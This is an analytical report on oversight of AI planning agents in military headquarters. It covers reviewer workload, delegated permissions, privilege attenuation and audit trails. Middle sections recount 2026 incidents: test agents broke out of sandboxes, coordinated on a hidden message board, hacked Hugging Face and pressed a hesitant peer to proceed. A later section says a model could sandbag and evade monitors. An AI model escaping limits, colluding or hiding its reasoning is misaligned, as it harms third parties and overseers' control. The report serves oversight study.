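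The calculation also leaves out the time that refusals take. Suppose the alert reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the sound answers as well. That makes about 15 rejections in a shift, and investigating them at 20 minutes each takes about five of the eight hours. The remaining three hours allow roughly 90 seconds for each answer, or less than eight seconds for each choice. The growing queue is enough to discourage the officer from refusing, even if nobody punishes refusals. Richard and colleagues describe a system that reallocates forces continuously, so its rate of output, not the number of staff, determines how much each officer has to monitor. Officers then have the least time to intervene when operations are most intense.

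### Five places to put the reviewer

A headquarters can put the reviewer at other points in the process.

| Design | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan before it runs | One stop for each request, before there are any results | Wrong inputs, stale data, and subtasks added later |
| Approve only consequential steps | A few stops, and the work of deciding which steps count | Choices that look routine, such as a source or a speed |
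| Approve the result | Four minutes an answer in the example | Anything the answer leaves out or the system has already done |
| Supervise with a veto | An officer's continuous attention | Whatever happens while the officer looks elsewhere |
| Sample afterwards | A long check of a few answers | Most individual errors, and harm already done |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of single actions. Users may have rejected some of these because they preferred something else, not because they found an error. A plan also omits details, such as the speed the system will assume for a tank.

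Checks partway through a task can add time, but they can also save it. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Neither figure measures whether participants caught more errors.

If the system stops for approval only at consequential steps, the officer receives far fewer requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its data were irreversible. If the river-crossing system made one call for each choice, 120 answers would involve 1,440 calls, and at that rate about 12 would need approval. The officer would have 40 minutes for each. A headquarters that tasks drones would have more irreversible calls than a software company, but probably still few enough to examine.

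A system that asks for approval only before consequential actions can miss important choices, because many of them don't look consequential. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), one agent asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants were still frustrated because it had chosen among several valid options without consulting them.

A veto requires the officer to keep watching. The same study found that live supervision narrowed people's attention, increased their mental load and reduced their sense of control. Participants had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen. Stopping an agent may also be easier than correcting it. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that an agent given new directions partway through didn't get back on track, so the work had to start again from a new prompt.

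Sampling gives a few answers the scrutiny that the others can't get. An officer on the next shift could spend 40 minutes on each of 12 answers chosen at random from the 120. If 14 of the 120 are flawed, and the officer finds every flaw in the sample, the chance of finding at least one flawed answer is about 79%. If the officer finds one, the commander learns that the system is making mistakes, but can't recall an order that a company has already carried out.

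These designs miss different things, so a combination is better than any one alone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching the check to the action's impact, with logs and later verification for low-risk steps and a preview or explicit approval for serious ones. It also favours drafts and dry runs where the task allows them. The river-crossing system could show its plan, draft the warning order, and wait for the officer's approval before sending anything or moving a drone. Officers could also check a sample of its finished answers for errors in the routine choices.

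### Which remedies have evidence

Showing rejected options would help an officer notice what the system left out. The list could include units that narrowly missed the cut-off and the assumption that excluded each one, such as a slow speed across wet fields. A related remedy is to use monitors to find consequential choices that the user never saw. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) offers a benchmark that measures whether monitors can find these choices and locate the evidence for them.

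Richard and colleagues report that transparency tends to improve operators' awareness and performance, but that some designs add mental load. Explanations can also increase over-reliance by making an output seem more plausible. And a list of rejected options can't include any the system never considered.

Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine, so they advise recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting known errors can separate the two explanations by showing how many a reviewer catches. If a headquarters planted five in each shift, it would have 100 after 20 shifts, enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Software would have to withdraw each planted answer before anyone acted on it. Anthropic's test shows that the measurement is possible, but it didn't measure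 whether people become more careful when they know errors have been planted.

Two reviewers tend to miss the same things, which limits how much a second one helps. If two officers each caught 70% of flawed answers and their mistakes were independent, only about one of the 14 would pass. In Anthropic's test, human testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Independent reviewers with the testers' overall catch rate would have caught about 16. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

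Two human officers might complement each other better if neither sees the other's verdict first. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively tested and trained. A second officer who saw a respected colleague's approval might therefore follow it. Using a second agent has the same problem. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed, although both could have been wrong for the same reason.

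The remaining remedy is to make the system wait by default when nobody answers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, major agent platforms have converged on pausing before consequential actions until a person makes an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's version can also hand control back to the person to change the inputs, so an officer could correct the speed and rerun the calculation.

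The evidence that extra time improves judgement is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more obscured aircraft. A pause helps only if the officer has something to check during it. At 05:40, a compulsory ten-minute wait would use half the time left to block the road.

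## Do limits on authority hold when tasks are passed on?

An officer can approve only what they have the authority to order. At the river crossing, the orchestrator acts on that approval through subagents, tools and services that other units run, and each of these needs some authority of its own. Delegated authority is what an agent is permitted to read, decide and do on someone's behalf. A limit on that authority is useful only if it still applies after the task has been handed over three or four times.

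### What a limit can cover

| Limit on | At the river crossing |
|---|---|
| Data | Read the track database and drone imagery, but not intercepted radio traffic |
| Tools | Call the route calculator, but not the service that redirects drones |
| Actions | Draft a warning order, but don't send it |
| Duration | Stop at 06:00, when the watch changes |
| Spending | Reserve at most 5,000 litres of fuel |
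| Further delegation | Give the terrain search to a subagent, which may not pass it on |

Limits can be finer than these. For example, a subagent might be allowed to read the positions in an intelligence database but not the column that names informants.

The right to delegate further needs its own limit because an agent that can do a task may not be able to judge whether another agent is fit to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes "meta-permissions" that control which permissions an agent may hand on. An agent that can't judge others well might have to consult an outside verifier before delegating.

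### Written limits and enforced limits

A headquarters can write "do not use the allied radar feed" in the system's instructions, or it can give the system's account no access to the feed. The model has to apply a written limit each time, and might treat an ally's report quoting the radar as permitted. Voroshilov's agent sometimes emailed ineligible people even when its instructions stated who was eligible. If the account has no access, any request for the feed fails regardless of how the model applies its instructions.

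South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Ordinary software enforces resource limits well, because a database is either on the permitted list or not. A task limit such as "Plan the defence of the crossing, but don't commit the reserve" is harder to turn into a list. They conclude that limits in plain language are convenient but not reliable enough to stand alone. In their design, a person writes the limit in plain language, a language model converts it into structured rules, and the person corrects the rules before they take effect. They leave the reliability of that conversion to later work.

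A limit can also get lost after the person has approved the rules. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine, and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this breaks as

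$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

where $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ is everything those let the agent do. The function $\alpha$ restates these effects in the policy's own terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is what the policy allows. The software may therefore permit less than the officer approved, but never more. At the river crossing, permission to warn the reserve company could become permission to send orders, and the message service would then accept an order to any company.

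### How an officer reads a source that nobody granted

The officer is allowed to read the track database and the drone imagery, but not the intercepted radio traffic. The orchestrator's account is allowed to read all three because the orchestrator serves the whole headquarters, including the intelligence cell.

The officer asks which units could reach the crossing by 06:00. The orchestrator creates a subagent to find out when the tank company will move, and gives it the orchestrator's own access. The subagent reads the intercepts and reports that the company will refuel until 02:00. The orchestrator includes this in its answer.

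Every permission check passes, because the subagent's account had access to C and the officer was entitled to read the orchestrator's reply. Yet the officer has learned what was in an intercept, and nobody decided to allow that. An officer who noticed this could get more out of C by asking narrower questions. Nobody was tricked here, but security engineers know a hostile version of this as the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials.

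The remedy is a rule that a subagent never holds more authority than its requester, which Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. Suppose $P_i$ is what the account of the $i$th agent in the chain may read, $N_i$ is what its task needs, and $P_0$ is what the officer may read. Then the agent may use only

$$E_i = E_{i-1} \cap P_i \cap N_i, \qquad E_0 = P_0$$

Each handover can remove sources but can't add any.

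| | Account may read | Task needs | May use under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | A, B | – | A, B |
| Orchestrator | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B |
| Subagent | A, B, C | C | Nothing |

The subagent's attempt to read C now fails. Zhou and Zhang would have the system look next for another plan that works within its existing permissions. For instance, recent drone imagery might show fuel trucks beside the tanks. If no such plan is good enough, the system can ask the intelligence cell to release only the refuelling time. Someone entitled to share that information then decides whether to do so. The officer may have to wait for the answer, and staff at a busy headquarters will be tempted to avoid the delay by giving everyone access to C.

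The rule controls who reads a source but not where its contents go afterwards. Suppose the intelligence chief, who is allowed to read source C, asked about the same company at 20:00, and the system stored "refuelling until 02:00" in its memory. At midnight, the officer's subagent finds that note without opening C. To prevent this, the software has to attach C's restrictions to everything derived from C, which is called information-flow control. This works only if the restrictions stay attached each time an agent rewrites the information.

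### One allowance, two subagents

Subagents can together exceed their requester's authority even when none of them does so alone. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent permitted to buy one item passes the job to two others, each also permitted to buy one, and together they buy two.

The same could happen with the 5,000 litres of fuel. If the orchestrator passes its limit unchanged to a supply subagent and an engineering subagent, each can reserve 4,000 litres and stay within the limit, although together they reserve 8,000. The solution is a shared record of what remains, which each agent must check and update in one indivisible step when it reserves fuel. The supply subagent's 4,000 litres would then leave only 1,000 for the engineering subagent. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that does this. It checks agents against the same record of authority that governs an organisation's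 human delegates, with limits on each transaction and on the total. That suits a headquarters, which already has rules about who may sign for what.

Lost replies cause a related problem. If the fuel depot doesn't answer, the system can't determine whether the reservation went through. Conventional software repeats the request with the same reference number, so the depot can ignore the duplicate. An agent may instead split the request in two or try another tool, and the reference numbers no longer match. Zhou and Zhang would count the fuel as possibly used until the depot confirms what happened.

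### Proving who sent the agent

A drone unit that receives a request from another headquarters' software needs to know whose request it is. South and colleagues argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has allowed. They propose three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the other two. The delegation token can also state what the agent may do, when that permission expires and how to check whether the user has revoked it. The design extends existing protocols, such as those that let a calendar app read a traveller's airline bookings.

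With these tokens, the drone unit could tell a request on behalf of the watch officer from one on behalf of a supply clerk who uses the same orchestrator. But a genuine token proves only that the officer signed the grant, not that the officer had authority over the drone, so the drone unit still needs its own list of people who may redirect it.

Engineers designed the underlying protocols so that access could continue after the user went offline. This is useful for a calendar but risky at a change of watch, when agents could go on acting for an officer who has gone off duty. Setting access to expire at the end of the watch would fix that. Broken communications are a harder problem. South and colleagues describe an alternative credential that a service can check without always contacting a central provider, but they note that revoking it takes extra work. A drone unit that lost its link at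 01:00 could verify that the officer had signed a grant at midnight, but could not check whether the officer had cancelled it at 02:00.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving an agent sensitive access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task. If monitoring flagged suspicious behaviour, software would cancel permissions along the whole chain of delegation. They have in mind online markets where agents bid for work. In a military headquarters, an enemy who could make one subagent look suspicious might shut down the whole request.

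They also warn that limits leave a wide range of requests that an agent will obey without question. As long as a request breaks no firm rule, each agent in a long chain may carry it out or pass it on, so a small misunderstanding at the top can spread a long way. They would therefore design agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them. Their framework and South and colleagues' are both proposals, so neither shows how well these measures work under pressure.

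Official standards are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, outlined a project to adapt existing methods of managing identity and access to agents. NIST used the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, and in November NIST was still planning the demonstration project (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Industry protocols already cover how agents log in and, in broad terms, what they may do, but Zhou and Zhang contrast these with the finer controls that researchers have proposed.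 A ministry that buys an orchestrator now will have to specify much of the detail itself.

### Agents that left their permitted scope in 2026

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing how well models could attack software. The tests were on civilian systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

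OpenAI ran its tests in isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the public internet, and agents with separate tasks were supposed to work apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past both limits. They communicated on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's own research network and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

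For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigate at the company for six days in total. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board between 7 and 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's other counts as more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents in the attack. These figures show the scale of the incident, but calculating how often agents break out would also require the number of agents that never joined the board.

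The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and the earliest incident dated from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, so at least one incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. A low rate is therefore less reassuring when a company runs so many agents and doesn't notice the incidents.

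The two companies' limits failed in different ways. The only limit on Anthropic's models was a statement that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because the outside supplier's test environments were misconfigured and had real access. OpenAI had put software barriers in place, but the agents found flaws in them. Enforcing a limit outside the model is still better than relying on an instruction, but the enforcing software can also have flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find them.

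Some of OpenAI's agents also recognised that they might be exceeding their authority. One described the attack in its reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" before it returned to its task. Another paused before it ran unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, though it had no authority to give orders. Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction, a message can provide facts for a decision without having the power to authorise it. If a subagent at the river crossing reports that the commander has approved a drone flight, the drone service should still look for the actual approval.

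OpenAI had disabled safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it maintains that its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The tasks also required the models to break into software, so the results are weak evidence of how often a planning assistant would leave its scope. The results are more relevant to agents for cyber defence, such as those planned for the Army's Project Griffin.

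The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI thinks the agents exceeded their limits partly because they had no safe way to give up. This may also apply to staff work, which produces requests that a system can't fulfil with its permissions, such as a request for the refuelling time when the officer may not read C. The system should be able to report that it can't answer, and its developers shouldn't train it to treat that report as a failure.

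Withdrawing permissions didn't end the problem either. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it.

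### Permitted steps that add up to harm

OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to a store of software packages, and they used the store as their first message board, leaving one another notes. They did not need to break anything to do this, because each agent had permission to use the store. Nobody had permitted them to organise, but the store's software had no rule that would have stopped them.

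A military system could do something similar without intending to evade its limits. Suppose the river-crossing system is allowed to close roads to civilian traffic and move checkpoints. At 02:00 it closes the northern road to keep it clear for the reserve company. At 02:30 it moves the soldiers who had been letting cars through the barrier on the southern road, and the barrier stays down. A village between the two roads now has no way out, although both actions were allowed.

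Software can check sequences as well as single steps. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on someone having written adequate restrictions and on the software admitting actions one at a time. A rule against closing both roads would have protected the village, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it. A cumulative limit such as Sahoo's irreversibility budget doesn't need a list of bad combinations, though it would help here only if closing a road had a high enough score. The headquarters still needs a person to check the overall situation for combinations that nobody foresaw.

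### What a vague order authorises

Suppose the commander's order is "keep the crossing open", and the system learns that friendly engineers plan to blow up the bridge at 05:00. Its account lets it message the engineers, because it sometimes has to ask them about timings. May it tell them to wait?

Richard and colleagues point out that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted it. The headquarters could allow the system to question the engineers but not instruct them, which would at least prevent it from cancelling the demolition by itself. That restriction still wouldn't settle what the commander meant by the order to keep the crossing open. The commander may have wanted it open all night, or only until the last battalion was across.

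Supporters of mission command would say that an order should leave such choices to the subordinate. That is reasonable when the choices are within the subordinate's authority, but an order's purpose doesn't by itself extend that authority to another unit's bridge. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorisation, in which an agent first gets limited access to explore the options, then asks for any extra permission its plan needs. At the river crossing, the system would read the engineers' schedule and ask the officer whether it may request a delay until 06:00. The officer can answer or refer the question to the commander. An agent that has lost contact can't ask, so its commander would have to decide at dusk whether the order covers the bridge.

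### Coalition operations

In a coalition, each nation has its own rules of engagement, classification system and chain of people who can authorise an action. Richard and colleagues imagine a national system joining a coalition's shared orchestrator. This changes who exchanges information with whom without any national authority having a say, though engineers would regard it as one more connection to test. The certified list of connected systems is immediately out of date, and that list had also set the limits of what each nation was answerable for.

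The rule about requesters becomes harder to apply too. Suppose officers from three nations look at the same screen. One may read sources A, B and C, another may read A, B and D, and their colleague may read only A and D. The limit can't be the authority of whoever typed the question, because all three will read the answer. The only sources that the system may use are

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{A,B,D\} \cap \{A,D\} = \{A\}$$

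so the shared answer rests on the track database alone. The system could instead prepare a separate answer for each nation from everything its officer may read. Each answer would use more evidence, but the officers might then plan a joint defence from lists that show different tanks.

Conditions on use are easier to lose than conditions on access. Suppose one nation lends a drone to watch the northern road, on condition that nobody uses its images to choose artillery targets. A subagent in that nation's system turns the images into a report, "six tanks in the orchard", which leaves out the condition. The orchestrator adds the report to the shared picture, and another nation's artillery staff fire on the orchard without breaking their own rules.

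Each nation can reduce this risk by keeping its own check on every request for its data or equipment. It can also attach conditions that the other nations' software can enforce, and let only its own officials relax them. The shared orchestrator would then have no account with access to everything. This takes time, since a change at 03:00 might require a call to a duty officer in another capital. Partners also have to build software that enforces one another's conditions. If the nation that lent the drone withdraws it, that nation's system can reject the next request immediately, but the nation can't take back a position that its partners have already read.

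## Can the record show who or what made each choice?

If a coalition partner's artillery fires on the orchard, an inquiry has to trace the report of "six tanks" back to the borrowed drone's images and find where the condition on their use disappeared. In some respects this is easier with software than with a human staff. A staff officer who picked a map at 02:00 may not remember why by morning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their own activity automatically, although these records contain only what the designers decided to store.

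### What an investigator needs

| Entry | Why it matters at the river crossing |
|---|---|
| The request as typed | "Could reach" may not mean what the system took it to mean |
| The plan and every revision | The orchestrator may have added or dropped a subtask partway through |
| Sources consulted and sources passed over | An unopened folder of drone imagery leaves no trace unless the software also stores the list of available sources |
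| Tool calls, with inputs and results | An arrival time means little without the speed and the route |
| What memory supplied | A note from Monday can affect Thursday's answer |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | The system may have changed since the error |
| Each approval | Someone gave it at a certain time and under some authority |
| What the approver saw | The officer may never have seen the assumption that mattered |

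These entries are most useful when software links them. Provenance is the record of where information came from and what people or software did to it. Richard and colleagues describe extensions of PROV, a web standard for provenance, that capture an agent's prompts, its tool calls and the connections between them almost as they happen. An investigator can then trace one line of an answer back to the evidence.

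### One wrong answer, two records

At midnight, an officer asks which enemy units could reach the crossing by 06:00. The system lists eleven units and recommends blocking the southern road, and the officer approves. At 03:00, a tank company that wasn't on the list arrives by the northern road.

If the system logs only inputs and outputs, the investigator has the question, the answer, the officer's name and the time of approval. Perhaps the system never searched for the company, no source had detected it, or a database listed it in the wrong place. The system may also have calculated that the company would arrive late, or found it but left it out of the final summary. Each fault needs a different repair, but the investigator can't tell from the log which one occurred.

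A full record of the trajectory looks more like this:

- **00:00** The orchestrator takes "could reach" to mean "in tonight's forecast conditions" and creates six subtasks.
- **00:01** A subagent queries the track database, which correctly places the company 45 kilometres away. Drone imagery is available, but the subagent doesn't open it.
- **00:02** Memory supplies a note from Monday, "northern road too soft for tanks". The weather service forecasts rain.
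- **00:03** The orchestrator calls the route calculator with a cross-country route at 6 kilometres an hour. The result is 07:30.
- **00:04** The system removes every unit due after 06:00.
- **00:05** The officer's screen shows eleven units and three options, but not the excluded company or its assumed speed.
- **00:12** The officer approves the southern option.

The investigator can now rule out most of the explanations. The route calculator is ordinary software, so the investigator can run it again at the road speed of 15 kilometres an hour and get 03:00. Monday's record shows that the memory note came from a report of one stuck lorry.

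| Question | Inputs and outputs only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the officer ask and receive? | Yes | Yes |
| Who approved the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the system find the company? | No | Yes, in the right place |
| Why was the company left off? | No | The calculated arrival was too late |
| Could the officer have noticed? | Only if the log includes the screen | No, the speed wasn't on the screen |
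| Where did the claim about the road come from? | No | One stuck lorry |
| Why did the model choose the cross-country route? | No | Not for certain |

### Why the model chose that route

Both the memory note and the rain forecast reached the model before it chose the cross-country route. Richard and colleagues note that a trace records which actions an agent took and which stored items were involved, but not which of those items changed its behaviour.

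The investigator can test the note by rerunning the step with and without it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the model picks the cross-country route in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 30 of 100 without it. The note clearly matters, but did it matter at midnight? Of the 90 wrong choices, at most 30 would have happened anyway, so the note made the difference in at least 60. It can't have made the difference in more than 70, because only 70 runs in 100 avoid the error without it. If the rates are exact, the chance that the note was decisive in a run that went wrong is therefore

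$$\frac{60}{90} \le p \le \frac{70}{90}$$

or between 67% and 78%. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same midnight run both with the note and without it.

Such a test also requires recreating the conditions of that night. Richard and colleagues describe instruments that save every model output, tool result and retrieved document, so that testers can replay a run without live sources. The replay covers only the exchanges the instruments captured. To find out what the model would have done without the note, testers must also let it choose again, which requires the same version of the model. A headquarters on the Pentagon's 30-day schedule for new models would therefore have to keep its old ones working.

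### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can be valuable evidence. After the July break-ins at Hugging Face, investigators could see that one agent had written that the attack might be out of scope, and had then carried on.

However, the model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice. Suppose the model wrote at 00:03, "Rain is forecast, so I'll use the cross-country speed." This doesn't mention the note in memory, yet removing that note in the reruns cut the wrong choice from 90 runs in 100 to 30. An investigator might accept the stated reason and miss the note's effect.

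OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

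Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something, so they don't measure how often its reasoning misleads in ordinary staff work. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and it saw no sign that the model conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only modestly reassuring for a headquarters, because many of the choices at the river crossing, such as which database or speed to use, are tasks of that kind. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

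Future models may write down even less. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any text. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI's own researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

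An investigator should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead and check it against the tool calls. If the model wrote that it had consulted drone imagery, the imagery service should have a record of a matching request.

### Identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for records of this kind. It assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to show regulators and others where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

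An identifier marks an action as an agent's and can specify which agent. It can link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If each subagent had a unique identifier, a drone service could record which one had requested a flight up the northern road. The orchestrator would have to register each subagent when creating it. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods for detecting when an agent had created another.

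One proposal is for both the company that runs an agent and the providers of its tools to keep logs. The company's log would show how a tool affected the agent, and the provider's log would show what the agent did to the tool. The logs can also be checked against each other. If a drone service recorded a flight that is missing from the orchestrator's log, either the orchestrator's log is incomplete or something else used its credentials.

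Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options for further study. Two years later, commercial practice was patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025.

| What developers document | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
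| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| Stable technical identifiers that a website can check | 7 |
| Web traffic made to resemble an ordinary browser's | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on the agent's requests | 1 |

For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. They didn't test the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some undocumented features may exist. Their index covers no military systems, whose contracts may be stricter. Still, a ministry that adapts a commercial agent shouldn't assume it comes with a full record.

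### Keeping the record in a war

A single request can leave records on several networks. The subagent that reads intercepted radio traffic keeps its log on an intelligence network, while the officer's request and approval are on a less secret one. An investigator cleared only for the less secret network might see that a subtask returned "refuelling until 02:00" but not how the subagent got that answer. Entries on both networks could carry the same request number, and the less secret network could store a digital fingerprint of each entry too secret to keep there. The investigator could then confirm that the hidden entry exists and is unaltered, and ask a cleared colleague to read it. Even this arrangement reveals that the headquarters had an intercept about the company. Combining all the entries in one file could also raise the file's classification.

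Contractors may hold other parts of the record. In May 2026, Edwards reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* on deals to put AI from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies on classified networks. She described the purpose of the deals but not who keeps the logs. Staufer and colleagues found a similar division in business software, where the platform can't foresee every use of an agent and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Secrecy can make the gap worse. Chan and colleagues reported that some cloud providers offered not to log customers' use of a language model, and that Google's version of this offer kept logs for only 72 hours. A ministry might want such an offer to protect its plans, but it would then need to keep the whole record itself, because under terms like Google's the provider's logs of the model's side of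 the exchange would be gone after three days.

The text is much easier to store than to read. If the river-crossing system gives 360 answers a day, and each trajectory, including its subagents, runs to 75,000 words, a year of text would take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. But at 250 words a minute, one trajectory would take five hours to read, and a day's worth would take 1,800 hours, so software has to do most of the sorting. One of Richard and colleagues' interviewees described systems that log each choice of tool and check the sequence against preset rules and risk indicators, with a trade-off between speed, accuracy and cost.

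The record needs either a copy of each query's result or a database that keeps its past versions. Engineers may want to store only the query, because images and database results take up much more space than text. But if the track database overwrites its midnight entry at 02:00, the same query will then return a different position. The record also has to last. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to outlive the agent that made them, because harm can appear late and another agent can inherit its memory. If Monday's log had been deleted on Wednesday, Thursday's investigator would have found the note about a soft road but no record of the stuck lorry.

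A command post that loses its link has to keep its log locally until the link returns, and the only copy could be destroyed with the vehicle. Its clock may also drift while the link is down, which matters if the inquiry has to decide whether an approval at 03:01 came before a drone launch at 03:02. Numbering the entries preserves their order within one machine, and including a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one exposes later tampering.

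It may be worse for an enemy to capture the record than for the record to be lost. A full record would reveal which sources the headquarters trusts, which roads worry the commander and what makes the system drop a unit from its list. An enemy who learned that a note about soft ground could make the system drop a tank company might try to plant another such note. Encryption and separate keys reduce that risk, and so does sending entries to a safer site and deleting the local copy, but a unit under radio silence may be unable to send anything. A headquarters near the front might sensibly keep detailed records only for requests that could lead to an attack or an irreversible action.

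Secrecy also limits who can check the chain of command's account of events. Without some outside access, the unit that approved a strike could also control the evidence about it. Chan and colleagues suggest varying both the detail and the number of records that each reader gets. In a defence ministry, a legislative committee might receive totals, such as how often officers overruled the system, while an inspector might receive individual trajectories with the names removed. A cleared investigator from outside the command could apply for a named officer's record, and an independent adjudicator would decide whether to release it.

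### What the official rules require

In February 2020, the Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, traceability, partly addresses this question. Under it, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how people developed it and how it operates. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should also be transparent and auditable.

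An auditor could use the principle to demand a list of the databases that engineers connected to the river-crossing system. It would be much harder to argue that the principle requires a record of why the orchestrator created six subtasks at midnight and never opened the drone imagery. The principle mainly concerns how people design and understand a system, but an orchestrator makes many of its choices after delivery.

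It is also uncertain whether the principle still applies. The January 2026 AI strategy doesn't mention the ethical use of AI and treats the idea of responsible AI with suspicion, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The article doesn't report that anyone rescinded the 2020 principles. The Department of the Air Force's website lists a 2021 memo on implementing responsible AI, but officials may no longer enforce it. Even if the principles remain in force, they are policy, not law, so the strategy's waiver board could set them aside.

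Britain's position is clearer. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive, and the ministry has since described Part 1 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The directive applies to digital systems as well as robots, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, so a planning assistant should fall within it. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles.

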